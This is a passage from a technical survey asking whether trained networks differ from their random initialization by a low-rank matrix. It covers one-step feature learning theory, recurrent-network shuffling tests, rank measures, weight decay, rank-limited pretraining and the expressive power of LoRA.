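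If both stages use the same examples, $R$ depends on the labels it is supposed to fit. Defining $R(f)$ as the smallest kernel norm over all choices of $v$ might remove this dependence, but a gradient step doesn't find the minimizing $v$. For example, if the target is $(\beta\cdot x)^2 - 1$, its average product with $x$ is zero, so $v$ contains only noise, even though a spike along $\beta$ could give the target a small kernel norm.

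### Step size and polynomial degree

The spike's strength is proportional to the step size. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) connects this strength to the degree of the polynomials the network can learn.

Form the feature matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and expand it in powers of $u_j\kappa_i$. Up to a constant, the degree-$k$ term is the outer product of the vectors with entries $\kappa_i^k$ and $u_j^k$. If the spike has strength $n^\alpha$, each $u_j$ has size about $n^{\alpha - 1/2}$. The strength of the degree-$k$ term is then about

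$$\sqrt n \cdot \sqrt n\; n^{k(\alpha - 1/2)} .$$

The largest singular value of the untrained features is of order $\sqrt n$. The degree-$k$ term exceeds it when $\alpha > (k-1)/(2k)$. The table converts these thresholds into strengths for $n = 1{,}000$ but ignores constants, so the strengths are only a rough guide.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Strength at $n = 1{,}000$ | Powers of $\kappa$ that stand out |
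|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | first |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | first and second |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13 | first to third |
| approaching 1/2 | approaching 32 | ever more |

In the limit, the training and test errors stay constant within each range of $\alpha$ and jump at the boundaries. Moniri and colleagues compare a purely linear target with one that also has a quadratic part and the same total label variance. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the errors for the two targets fall together up to about $\alpha = 1/4$ and then separate, as the network begins to learn the quadratic part. But if the target has no linear part, the step gives no improvement in the limit.

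At $\alpha = 1/2$, where the spike is as large as $W_0$ in Frobenius norm, no fixed number of powers is enough. Dandi and colleagues treat this case rigorously. They condition on $\kappa$, because it shifts all the units together, and approximate the rest of each feature by a linear function plus noise. They then replace the random feature matrix with nonrandom expressions in $\kappa$ and $u$ that give the same error in the limit. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on one projection, an odd activation, and initial output weights drawn from finitely many values.

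The remainder $\Delta$ needs more care at this step size. It changes each unit's weight vector by a random amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, compared with an initial length of 1. If the first batch has only a fixed multiple of $d$ examples, this change does not vanish. Cui and colleagues treat it as extra independent noise in $W_0$, while Dandi and colleagues show that it also has directional structure. Once the first batch grows at least as fast as $d^{1+\epsilon}$ for some $\epsilon > 0$, however, the largest singular value of

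$$W_1 - (W_0 + u\beta^\top)$$

goes to zero, where $W_1$ denotes the weights after the step. The form $W_0 + uv^\top$ is then accurate, and $v$ can be replaced by the true direction $\beta$.

Dandi and colleagues find that, even then, the random range of the features' singular values can widen and develop a longer tail, instead of staying the same with a few outliers added. Someone who inspected only the features could therefore think the weights had changed in a more complicated way than by a rank-one matrix.

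### Uneven inputs and repeated steps

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, add a direction $q$ of unusually high variance to Gaussian inputs. The gradient then has a part driven by the prediction errors and a part aligned with $q$. If the standard deviation along $q$ is about $n^\nu$, then under their technical conditions and with smooth activations, the gradient is approximately rank one when $\nu$ is below 1/4 and can have rank two when $\nu$ is between 1/4 and 1/2. The part aligned with $q$ dominates when $\nu$ is above 1/2.

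A low-rank change to the weights can therefore contain little information about the labels. On MNIST images, Sonthalia and colleagues estimate $\nu \approx 0.78$, and the main direction of the gradient comes from the images. On features that a pretrained network extracts from CIFAR-10 photographs, they estimate $\nu \approx 0.36$, and the error-driven part dominates. Adding noise to the MNIST inputs weakens the part aligned with $q$ and strengthens the error-driven part.

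The direction of $v$ also depends on the scale of the initial output. When the output is near zero, the errors nearly equal the labels, and $v$ points along $\sum_i y_i x_i$. When it is of order one, the initial predictions also affect $v$. Sonthalia and colleagues consider Moniri and colleagues' alignment result wrong at this larger scale. But Moniri and colleagues' network starts with an output of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the objection doesn't apply to their theorem in the setting they define.

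Ba and colleagues prove, for odd activations, that repeating small steps with strengths of order one leaves the retrained network no better than the best linear model, provided the number of steps stays fixed as the network grows. In their simulations, the linear description could fail after longer training.

Many steps can add up to a low-rank change, depending on how much their directions turn. Sonthalia and colleagues track the main direction of the gradient while normalizing the weight vectors. When the network's initial output is small, this direction stays nearly constant, so successive steps largely reinforce the same rank-one term. When the initial output is larger, the direction turns substantially, and the accumulated change can have a higher rank than each step.

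Wide-network limits with feature learning are one way to go beyond a single gradient step. Ba and colleagues note that their largest step has the same scaling as the *maximal update parametrization* of Greg Yang and Edward Hu. This choice of initial sizes and learning rates lets hidden features change by an order-one amount at any width. In a fully connected network, $T$ gradient steps with batch size $B$ change a weight matrix by a sum of at most $TB$ outer products. If $T$ and $B$ stay fixed as the width grows, the change has low rank relative to the matrix, even though the network is no longer in the kernel regime.

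In a deeper layer, a small spike can have a large effect. A Gaussian input of length $\sqrt{1000}$ has a component of only about 1 along a typical $v$, which is why the first layer needed such a large step. Hidden activations on related inputs, however, can share a direction. If an activation vector of that length points along $v$, a spike of strength 3, which barely changes the Frobenius norm, produces an output three times as long as the output from $W_0$.

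Language models train on far more tokens than the width of any of their weight matrices, so this counting argument does not explain low rank in them. For the weight change to be low-rank, the tokens' outer products would have to align. A wide-network limit determines the trained function by following the training process, in which the labels influence the features at every step, so it does not automatically provide a functional $R$ either.

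### Recurrent networks and the shuffling test

In the two-layer analysis, $u$ and $v$ barely depend on $W_0$. The output weights determine one and the data determine the other, so $W_0$ can be treated as a random matrix independent of both. This independence fails in recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix repeatedly.

In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) train recurrent networks of $N = 256$ neurons on three tasks from neuroscience. The networks remember the signs of recent pulses, use a context cue to choose which of two noisy signals to judge, or compare two pulses separated by a delay. Training can change every recurrent weight. The initial recurrent weights $W_0$ have variance $g^2/N$, so $g$ sets the strength of the random connections, and the Frobenius norm of $W_0$ is about $16g$.

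Schuessler and colleagues measure the rank that matters for the task by keeping $W_0$ intact and discarding all but the largest singular values of the change. The *functional rank* is the smallest number of singular values that brings the loss below 5% of its initial level. Its average over runs is between 2 and 10 on all three tasks. Stronger random connections speed up learning until the network becomes chaotic, and they reduce the size of the change needed.

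They then shuffle the entries of $W_0$ and add back the same learned change. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the entries but destroys any relationship between $W_0$ and the change. Performance deteriorates sharply except when the initial connections are very weak, so the learned change depends on the particular $W_0$ from which training started.

A linear recurrent network shows where this dependence comes from. Let $m$ be its input vector and $w$ its readout vector, both random and fixed. With a constant input, the network settles to the output

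$$z = w^\top (I - W)^{-1} m .$$

If the target output is $\hat z$, the initial direction of training is

$$\hat z\; B^\top w\, m^\top B^\top, \qquad B = (I - W_0)^{-1} .$$

This matrix has rank one, but both of its directions depend on all of $W_0$ through $B$. The random matrix amplifies the effect of a change matched to it. To first order, the output grows $1/(1-g^2)^2$ times as fast as it would without random connections, a factor of 2.4 at $g = 0.6$. Shuffling $W_0$ removes this amplification and raises the predicted loss back to 35% of its initial value at $g = 0.6$ and 93% at $g = 0.9$. Simulations agree qualitatively, with notable deviations for larger targets.

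The model also explains why the rank of the change stays low when nothing in the training procedure limits it. Early in training, the largest singular value of the change grows in proportion to training time, and the second largest grows in proportion to the cube of training time. Training reaches the target before the second largest becomes important.

The shuffling test shows only that the effect of the low-rank change depends on its $W_0$, so a function-space result would have to describe the two together. The test does not show that different random starts lead to different functions. In the linear model, training from another $W_0$ would produce a different $B$ and a different matching change, but the same final output.

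Schuessler and colleagues find a similar pattern in a larger model, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates) trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Adding a rank-10 approximation of the change made by training to $W_0$ recovers the final accuracy. The trained matrices are not themselves low-rank, so approximating them directly takes more than half of the 256 singular values to come close to that accuracy.

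### The same construction in attention

If an attention head's key-query matrix is $W_0 + uv^\top$, each score equals, up to scaling, the random term $x_i^\top W_0\, x_j$ plus the product of projections $(x_i\cdot u)(v\cdot x_j)$. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) solves a related case without the random term. Each sequence has $L$ tokens of Gaussian noise. In positive sequences, a few randomly chosen tokens also contain a signal of strength $\theta$ along a fixed direction $\xi$. The classifier gives token $x$ the score $q\cdot x$, averages the tokens with softmax weights, and applies a linear readout $w$.

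For long sequences, attention with suitable weights classifies perfectly once $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\log L}$, roughly the size of the largest noise value among $L$ tokens. Linear classifiers need $\theta$ to grow faster than $\sqrt L$. At $L = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt{2\log L}$ is about 3.7 and $\sqrt L$ is about 32.

In the training analysis, both $q$ and $w$ start at zero. The first gradient step moves $w$ partly toward $\xi$ but leaves $q$ at zero, because attention cannot affect the output while the readout is zero. The second step moves $q$ along the product of $w$ and the covariance of the tokens within each sequence. As the number of examples per dimension grows, $q$ lines up with $\xi$, but possibly with the wrong sign, in which case attention suppresses the informative tokens. The class balance and the learning rates determine the sign.

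Barnfield and colleagues then freeze $q$, retrain $w$ on fresh data and derive the exact test error. The softmax depends on each token only through its projection on $q$, so the proof can treat this projection separately. The other components remain Gaussian and enter linearly, as they do for a two-layer network once $\kappa$ is fixed. The same reduction would work if $q$ were a fixed random vector, because the scores would still depend on one projection. But with a full random matrix $W_0$, the scores depend on every component of the tokens.

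The step of the two-layer proof that retrains the output layer also applies directly to an attention head with a full key-query matrix. If that matrix is fixed, the head's output is linear in its value weights, so ridge regression again minimizes a kernel norm. The proof's earlier steps are harder to reproduce for attention.

Consider first the claim that the gradient has rank one. For a query token $x_q$, let $c_j$ be the output that token $j$ would produce if it received all the attention, and let $s_j$ be its actual attention weight. The derivative of the head's output with respect to the key-query matrix is

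$$x_q \Big(\sum_j s_j\,(c_j - \bar c)\,x_j\Big)^{\!\top}, \qquad \bar c = \sum_j s_j c_j .$$

Suppose attention starts nearly uniform and $c_j = w\cdot x_j$ for a fixed readout $w$. The sum is then approximately the covariance of the sequence's tokens times $w$. If this covariance is similar across sequences, the gradient averaged over examples is nearly rank one. But if the readout is random, the key side of that matrix contains little information about the task until the readout has learned something. With random attention of ordinary size, the weights $s_j$ also vary with $W_0$, and a proof would have to bound the resulting remainder, which the two-layer argument for fluctuations in $\sigma'$ does not do.

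Separate query and key weights introduce another difficulty. If the gradient with respect to their product is $uv^\top$, a small step on both factors changes the product, up to sign and step size, by

$$u\,(W_K W_K^\top v)^\top + (W_Q W_Q^\top u)\,v^\top .$$

The change has rank at most two, but its directions depend on the initial weights, as in the recurrent network. For Gaussian weights with $d = 512$ and $d_k = 64$, the sizes in the original base transformer, the cosine between $v$ and $W_KW_K^\top v$ is only about 1/3. We therefore cannot use the two-layer proof's assumption that the low-rank change is independent of $W_0$.

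The random part is also harder to average out in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the low-rank term adds 2 to the difference between their scores. Without a random part, the favored token receives 88% of the attention. If many heads share this low-rank term but have independent random score differences with variance one, the average is 84%. This average corresponds to $m_0$ in the two-layer network. But in a single head, the favored token receives 73% if the random difference is $-1$ and 95% if it is $+1$. A two-layer network in the proportional limit averages over a number of units comparable to $d$, while the original base transformer has only eight heads per layer.

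## Do trained transformers differ from their random start by a low-rank matrix?

In small transformers trained without weight decay, a few directions account for much of the change in the key-query matrices. But nobody appears to have tested whether those directions are enough to reproduce the trained model. In longer training runs, weight decay can also remove most of the random starting matrix $W_0$.

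Most published measurements concern the trained matrix $W$ itself and say little about the change $W - W_0$. A large random matrix has full rank, and a low-rank change leaves its rank nearly full. Conversely,

$$\mathrm{rank}(W - W_0) \ge \mathrm{rank}(W_0) - \mathrm{rank}(W).$$

If training turned a random matrix of rank 1,000 into one of rank 100, the change would have rank at least 900. Low rank in the trained weights is therefore evidence against a low-rank change, unless the initial matrix $W_0$ is close to zero.

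### Measures of rank

The exact rank is of little use for trained weights, because even tiny noise makes every singular value nonzero. Researchers therefore use smoother measures. For a matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the *stable rank* is $\|W\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$. The *effective rank* is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$. The *pseudo-rank* is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 95% of the sum of all of them.

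These measures can give very different values. The table lists approximate values for three matrices: a 1,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix $W_0$ with entries of variance 1/1,000, $W_0$ plus a spike of strength 3, and a change made of a spike of strength 10 plus random noise of Frobenius norm 10.

| Measure | $W_0$ | $W_0$ plus a spike | Spike plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
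| Stable rank | 250 | 91 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 805 | 804 | 738 |
| Pseudo-rank | 768 | 767 | 764 |

The matrix in the second column differs from $W_0$ by a rank-one change, yet it has high rank on every measure. In the third column, the stable rank is 2, but the spike accounts for only half of the squared Frobenius norm, so a low stable rank doesn't mean that we can ignore the rest of the change.

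None of these numbers describes the function the network computes. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) adds random noise to the weight matrices of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, as large in each matrix as the change that turned the base model into an assistant. The effective rank of the weights changes by only 0.5%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems falls from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Learning which directions matter requires removing the smaller singular values and measuring the loss. The rank needed to preserve the loss depends on the data and on the rest of the network.

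### Why rank can grow in stages

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* proves its theorem for attention heads whose key, query, value and output matrices are diagonal, with only the attention weights trained. The network's output then depends on these weights only through products $u_i v_i$, where $u_i$ is an entry of a key or value matrix and $v_i$ is the matching entry of the query or output matrix. Under gradient flow, the two weights behave like the key and query rows in the earlier two-dimensional example. Their sum grows at $g_i$ times its own size, where $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $u_i v_i$ rises. (If $g_i$ is negative, their difference grows instead.) All the weights start at a tiny size $\alpha$. While they remain tiny, $g_i$ hardly changes, so a weight takes about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$ time to reach ordinary size.

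Suppose $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and two products start with growth rates 2 and 1. At about time 6.9, the weights of the first reach order 1, while those of the second are still about $10^{-3}$. The first product then settles quickly at a stationary point, which changes the second one's rate, say to 0.5. The second then needs another 13.8 units of time to reach order 1.

In the limit $\alpha \to 0$, training alternates between plateaus of length proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$ and much shorter transitions. At most one new product becomes large in each transition. Since the rank of a diagonal matrix is its number of nonzero entries, each transition adds at most 1 to the rank of a single key-query or value-output matrix, in one head of one layer.

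The theorem assumes that no two products become large at the same time, that each stationary point is a strict local minimum with respect to the weights already in use, and that small disturbances don't change where a transition ends. The paper checks these assumptions on a single diagonal head with 50-dimensional tokens. The weights return to their previous path after random disturbances.

As in greedy low-rank learning, the labels affect the rates $g_i$ at every stage, so the theorem gives a procedure for finding the trained function but not a functional $R$.

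### Measured changes in vision and language transformers

The same paper's experiments drop most of the theorem's assumptions:

| | Theorem | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | Diagonal | Unrestricted |
| Trained weights | Attention only | All layers |
| Starting weights | Vanishingly small | Default size |
| Loss | Strict local minimum at each stage | Cross-entropy |
| Optimizer | Gradient flow | Adam |
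| Measure | Number of large products | Stable rank of the change |

The most important difference is the size of the starting weights. When $W_0$ vanishes, $W$ and $W - W_0$ are the same matrix, so only the experiments, not the theorem, address whether training makes a low-rank change to a substantial random matrix.

The experiments cover a six-layer vision transformer trained for 500 epochs on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the larger ViT-Base trained for 360 epochs on ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 trained for three epochs on the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103, all without weight decay. In each case, the difference between the trained and initial matrices, for both the key-query and value-output products, has a stable rank that rises gradually and stays low compared with that of the initial matrix. The effect is stronger with smaller initial weights but also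 occurs at the default size. On CIFAR, stochastic gradient descent gives similar results to Adam.

The paper plots these stable ranks as curves and does not list their values. Each head in the six-layer model multiplies two 512-by-128 matrices. For comparison, if the entries of these matrices were independent random numbers, the product would have rank 128 and a stable rank of about 41.

This is the most direct evidence for the premise, because the experiments measure the change itself and use ordinary starting weights. But a change with low stable rank can still leave a large remainder when approximated by a low-rank matrix, as the third column of the first table shows. The measurements also leave out the feed-forward matrices, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer block.

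### A related theorem for smooth networks

A theorem for ordinary feed-forward networks comes closer to the form $W_0 + UV^\top$. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with $d$ inputs, $K$ outputs and one hidden layer. Only the inner weights are trained, by gradient descent on the squared error. The inner weights start as a small multiple of a matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. The inputs have equal variance in every direction.

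The starting weights and the first gradient determine two subspaces of dimension $2K$. The part of the weight change that maps one subspace to the other has rank at most $2K$. In Xu and colleagues' example with 32 inputs and four classes, this rank is at most 8 out of a possible 32. The theorem bounds how much each step can change the rest of the matrix. The bound is small if the gradient's $K$ main directions have changed little since the start and its other singular values are small. To estimate the bound over training, Xu and colleagues also assume that the gradient shrinks geometrically, as it does in their experiments.

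In those experiments, the low-rank part accounts for almost all of the change. The same is true of deeper networks and of networks trained with Adam or Muon. The effect is weaker with ReLU than with smooth activations such as GELU.

It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. The theorem requires fewer than $d/2$ outputs, while the language model OLMo-2-1B has a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. The condition would easily hold for CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and a hidden size of 512. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* reports that the rank of the change grows less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This is consistent with the number of outputs limiting the rank, but the datasets and models differ in many other ways.

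### Learning a new pattern need not add one rank

The function a transformer computes can also change in stages that don't indicate the rank of its weights. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, train one-block transformers to predict the next token from the previous 12. These 12 positions form three groups of four, and each group influences the next token by a different amount.

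At first, all three heads attend to the most influential group. One head then moves to the second group, and later another moves to the third. The model's outputs first approach those of a predictor that uses only the first group, then one that uses the first two, and finally the full predictor. With too little data, training reaches fewer of these stages, and the best early-stopped model is close to one of the simpler predictors. These results describe a bias in terms of functions, but only for this task. The accompanying theory uses a simplified regression problem and heads that start almost identical.

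Yüksel and colleagues do not measure $W - W_0$, and we can't infer its rank from the attention pattern alone, because matrices of very different rank can produce the same pattern. Their explicit construction for looking back a fixed number of positions uses one outer product per position, so its rank is about 100 for 100 positions. A rank-two matrix gives the same pattern in the limit of large weights if we place the positions around a circle and make each score proportional to the cosine of the angle between a position and the one the head should attend to.

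### What the trained weights look like

Random matrix theory can help look for learned structure without knowing $W_0$. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the interval that the singular values of a large random matrix fill, so values outside that interval suggest learning. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) applies this test to BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices have clear outliers, whose singular vectors line up with directions in which the layer's inputs vary strongly. The matrices that combine the heads' outputs follow the Marchenko–Pastur law much more closely.

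*Transforming Rank* (2026) finds a similar mixture in GPT-2 Medium. The paper compares the singular directions of the two feed-forward matrices in each of the model's 24 blocks, using a score that equals 1 for unrelated random matrices. The average score is 0.96, but the 20 most aligned of the 1,024 directions score near 5.

We would expect this from a random matrix plus a few spikes. But Boncoraglio and colleagues' formula for a trained attention head showed that the random part doesn't have to be left over from $W_0$.

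Some of what the model has learned also lies outside the large outliers. Staats and colleagues divide the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten groups by size and remove one group at a time. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth harms predictions more than removing some of the middle groups. These matrices are rectangular, and a random 1,024-by-4,096 matrix has singular values between about 0.5 and 1.5 times their typical size. Since none of these values is near zero, training can store information by shrinking a direction as well as by strengthening it.

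Shrinking one singular value to zero is a rank-one change, so this finding is compatible with a low-rank $W - W_0$ if training shrinks only a few directions. But a tenth of the spectrum contains about 100 directions, and if training shaped most of them, $W - W_0$ would have a rank of at least about 100. Truncating $W$ would discard these directions, while truncating $W - W_0$ would keep them if the shrinkage was large.

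Several other papers find concentrated spectra in trained weights, but these spectra need to be compared with those of random matrices. According to *VeFA* (2025), the top two thirds of the singular directions hold more than 99% of the spectral energy in RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 Medium and the image model CLIP ViT-B/16. In a square Gaussian matrix, the top two thirds already account for about 97% of the sum of squared singular values. The effective ranks of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B are 84% and 86% of the maximum, compared with about 81% for a square Gaussian matrix and more for rectangular ones.

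Truncation is a more demanding test. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) truncates the weights of LLaMA-2 7B, allowing a different rank for each matrix. Removing 10% of the total rank raises perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 7.03 to 7.13. Removing 30% raises it to 14.41, and removing 50% raises it to about 1,837.

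Query and key matrices compress much better than the feed-forward up- and down-projections. At the 50% setting, most query matrices keep fewer than 400 of their 4,096 singular values. Without further training, that setting ruins the model, so rank 400 does not preserve the loss. Even if these matrices did have rank 400, their change from a full-rank start would have rank at least 3,696. Jaiswal and colleagues present their results as evidence that weights become low-rank, but low-rank trained weights would be evidence against a low-rank change from an ordinary random start.

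When the starting weights are tiny, $W$ and $W - W_0$ nearly coincide, so low-rank structure in one is evidence of it in the other. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) tracks query matrices in Chronos, a forecasting transformer that starts from very small weights, and finds that low-rank structure emerges as the matrices grow. This result supports the small-initialization theory.

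Changes in the rank of $W$ during training are harder to interpret. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of attention weights drops sharply early in language training and then levels off. A single spike could cause such a drop, as in the first table. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the effective rank falls when a transformer trained on modular addition starts to generalize. One spike barely affects the effective rank, so training must have changed much of the spectrum.

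### How weight decay erases the start

With the optimizer AdamW, each training step multiplies the existing weights by $1 - \gamma_t\lambda$, where $\gamma_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and then adds the gradient-based update. After $T$ steps,

$$W = sW_0 + \text{accumulated updates}, \qquad s = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - \gamma_t\lambda) \approx e^{-\lambda\sum_t \gamma_t}.$$

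We can calculate $s$, the share of $W_0$ that remains after training, for OLMo-2-1B from the training settings in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the run has about 14,300 steps, and about 73% of $W_0$ remains with the default decay of 0.1, or about 4% with a decay of 1.0. At 140 tokens per parameter and the default decay, about 3% remains. A key-query matrix is a product of two such factors, so it keeps only a share $s^2$ of its initial value. With the default decay, this is about 54% at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.1% at 140.

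Subtracting $W_0$ from such a model is therefore misleading. If $s = 0.73$, the difference $W - W_0$ contains $-0.27\,W_0$, which has full rank. In the 1,000-by-1,000 example with a spike of strength 3, the difference would have a stable rank of about 9, even though the updates have rank one. Subtracting $sW_0$ instead avoids this problem. The experiments in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* don't have it because they use no weight decay.

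The accumulated updates may also have high rank in long runs. The fully trained OLMo-2-1B was trained on about 144 times as many tokens as the shorter run, so very little of $W_0$ should remain. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* finds that its attention matrices nevertheless have nearly full pseudo-rank, which must come mostly from training. This is the strongest evidence against the premise for modern language models, though weak noise can also produce a high pseudo-rank, as in the third column of the first table.

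Longer training does not always have this effect. At the default decay, the models trained on 140 tokens per parameter had somewhat lower rank than those trained on 20. The paper conjectures that the difference in learning-rate schedules caused this. Even at a decay of 1.0, the value-output matrices stayed close to full rank.

Adam can add rank in another way. Under sign descent, its simplest idealization, only the signs of the gradient remain:

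$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 & 2.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 1.5\\ -1.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank two and the second has rank three. With 1,000 rows and columns, the same pattern turns a gradient of rank two into an update of rank 1,000, but the update's stable rank is only about 2.5. Adam can therefore raise the exact rank greatly while the stable rank stays low. If noise dominates the gradient, however, the signs are nearly random and the update's stable rank is high too.

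Updates in a consistent direction add up in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Longer training should therefore raise the rank mainly when the updates keep adding new directions from the data, or when the main directions have stopped growing. The GPT-2 experiment made three passes over about 100 million words. Even the shorter OLMo run used 30 billion tokens, about a hundred times as much text.

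### Pretraining with a rank limit

If low-rank structure were sufficient, models trained under a rank limit should match those trained without one. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compare five such methods with ordinary training on web text, using models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. The rank limit is 128 for the smallest model and 256 for the others. The methods limit different things:

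| Method | What has limited rank | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank training | Nothing | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 |
| GaLore | Each update | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 |
| Fira | The optimizer's memory | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 |
| CoLA | The weight matrices | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | The weights, apart from a sparse part | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 |
| ReLoRA | The change between merges | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 |

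The last three columns give perplexity, so lower is better. CoLA replaces each matrix with two thin ones with a nonlinearity between them, and at 350 million parameters it nearly matches full-rank training, so a good language model of this size doesn't need full-rank matrices. But CoLA has no large random matrix $W_0$, so its success isn't evidence that trained weights have the form $W_0 + UV^\top$.

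ReLoRA comes closest to that form. It trains a low-rank change to the random weights, merges it into them, and starts a new one. It also performs by far the worst of the methods compared. This is evidence against training a low-rank change from scratch, but it isn't a clean test of the premise. Repeated merges can raise the total rank above the limit, and the comparison has only one run per method and size. Unconstrained training might also pass through high-rank changes before reaching a low-rank one.

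Full-rank training produced weights of higher rank than any of the limited methods. The study's measurements of weight changes start from saved checkpoints instead of $W_0$, so they don't give the rank of the full change.

A rank limit can also affect which function the model learns. At 350 million parameters, CoLA and full-rank training have nearly equal perplexity, but CoLA scores 55.5 on the reading-comprehension test ReCoRD, while the full-rank model scores 45.4. Each was trained only once, so some of that gap could be due to chance.

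### Truncating the change and replacing the start

To test the premise directly, one could take every weight matrix of a trained transformer, compute $W - sW_0$, keep only its $r$ largest singular values, add $sW_0$ back and measure the loss. The smallest $r$ that preserves the loss would be the rank that matters for the function. A second test would keep the learned change but replace $W_0$ with a new random draw. Neither experiment appears to have been published for a trained transformer, although Schuessler and colleagues did both for recurrent networks, shuffling the entries of $W_0$ instead of drawing new ones. The first test wouldn't require a new training run, since Pythia's public checkpoints include the initial weights.

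If much of $W_0$ remains in a trained model, replacing it would probably break the model. In the Qwen3-0.6B experiment, random noise no larger than the post-training change destroyed most of the model's mathematical ability. The paper reports that post-training changes were 1% to 13% of the size of the weights across seven pairs of models. Replacing a substantial $W_0$ would add far more noise than that.

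Staats and colleagues show that trained layers can depend strongly on the details of a random layer. They train a fully connected image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random values, and it reaches 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers train. When they then remove singular values that make up 80% of the sum in those two layers, the fully trained network still reaches 50%, but the one with frozen layers falls to chance accuracy.

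As with the shuffling test in recurrent networks, such a failure would not show that different random starts lead to different functions. Testing this would require training transformers from several random starts on the same data in the same order and comparing their outputs on new inputs.

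## Low-rank adaptation: when the low-rank change is imposed

Little theory explains why ordinary training of a nonlinear network would produce a low-rank change. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, describe the existing theory as almost entirely limited to deep linear networks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the problem by imposing a low-rank change $UV^\top$. It freezes $W_0$ and trains only the thin factors $U$ and $V$.

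Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021 for fine-tuning, or training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, so $W_0$ is usually a pretrained matrix. Many of the proofs would also work for a random $W_0$, but some of their assumptions are plausible only after pretraining.

An $m \times n$ matrix has $mn$ entries, while the two $r$-column factors have $r(m+n)$ in total. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

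One factor, say $U$, starts at zero and the other starts at random Gaussian values $V_0$. Their product is then zero, so training begins at the function that $W_0$ computes. If both factors started at zero, neither would ever move, because each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor. Where a step of full fine-tuning would add $\eta G$ to the matrix, the first LoRA step adds $\eta\, G V_0 V_0^\top$, so $V_0$ determines how much of each part of the gradient is applied to the matrix.

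### Which functions a low-rank change can reach

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask what rank is enough to turn one network into another, whether or not training would find the right change. They start with a frozen product of $L$ square matrices and a single target matrix. Let $E$ be the difference between the target and the product. If every layer can change by rank $R$, the smallest possible error in spectral norm is

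$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E),$$

under mild conditions that random matrices satisfy. The ranks add up across layers, so ten changes of rank 4 can correct an error of rank 40.

For ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee also train the biases. With large enough biases, every unit in a group of layers stays active on all inputs of bounded size, so the group is linear until its last ReLU and can match one layer of the target. If the frozen network has width $D$, random weights, and $M$ layers for each layer of the target, rank $D/M$ is enough for this with probability 1. At width 1,024, using rank 8 would require a frozen network 128 times as deep as the target. The adapters would then contain about twice as many parameters as the target network.

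In experiments with width 16 and $M = 2$, the error came close to zero at the predicted rank of 8 for both random and pretrained frozen networks. Below that rank, Zeng and Lee bound the error by singular values such as $\sigma_{RM+1}$. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) wrongly calls this bound independent of the rank $R$, which appears in the index. But it correctly notes that the bound doesn't account for the training algorithm, and it uses gradient flow to derive a final loss for each rank.

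For transformers without skip connections, Zeng and Lee prove that adapters of rank $D/2$, mostly on the attention matrices, can turn a frozen model, even a random one, into any target of the same size. Half the width is enough because attention scores depend on a product of two matrices, and both can change. But an adapter of rank $D/2$ on a $D \times D$ matrix has $D^2$ trainable numbers, as many as the matrix itself. The required rank falls only if the frozen model is already close to the target, as one might hope it is after pretraining.

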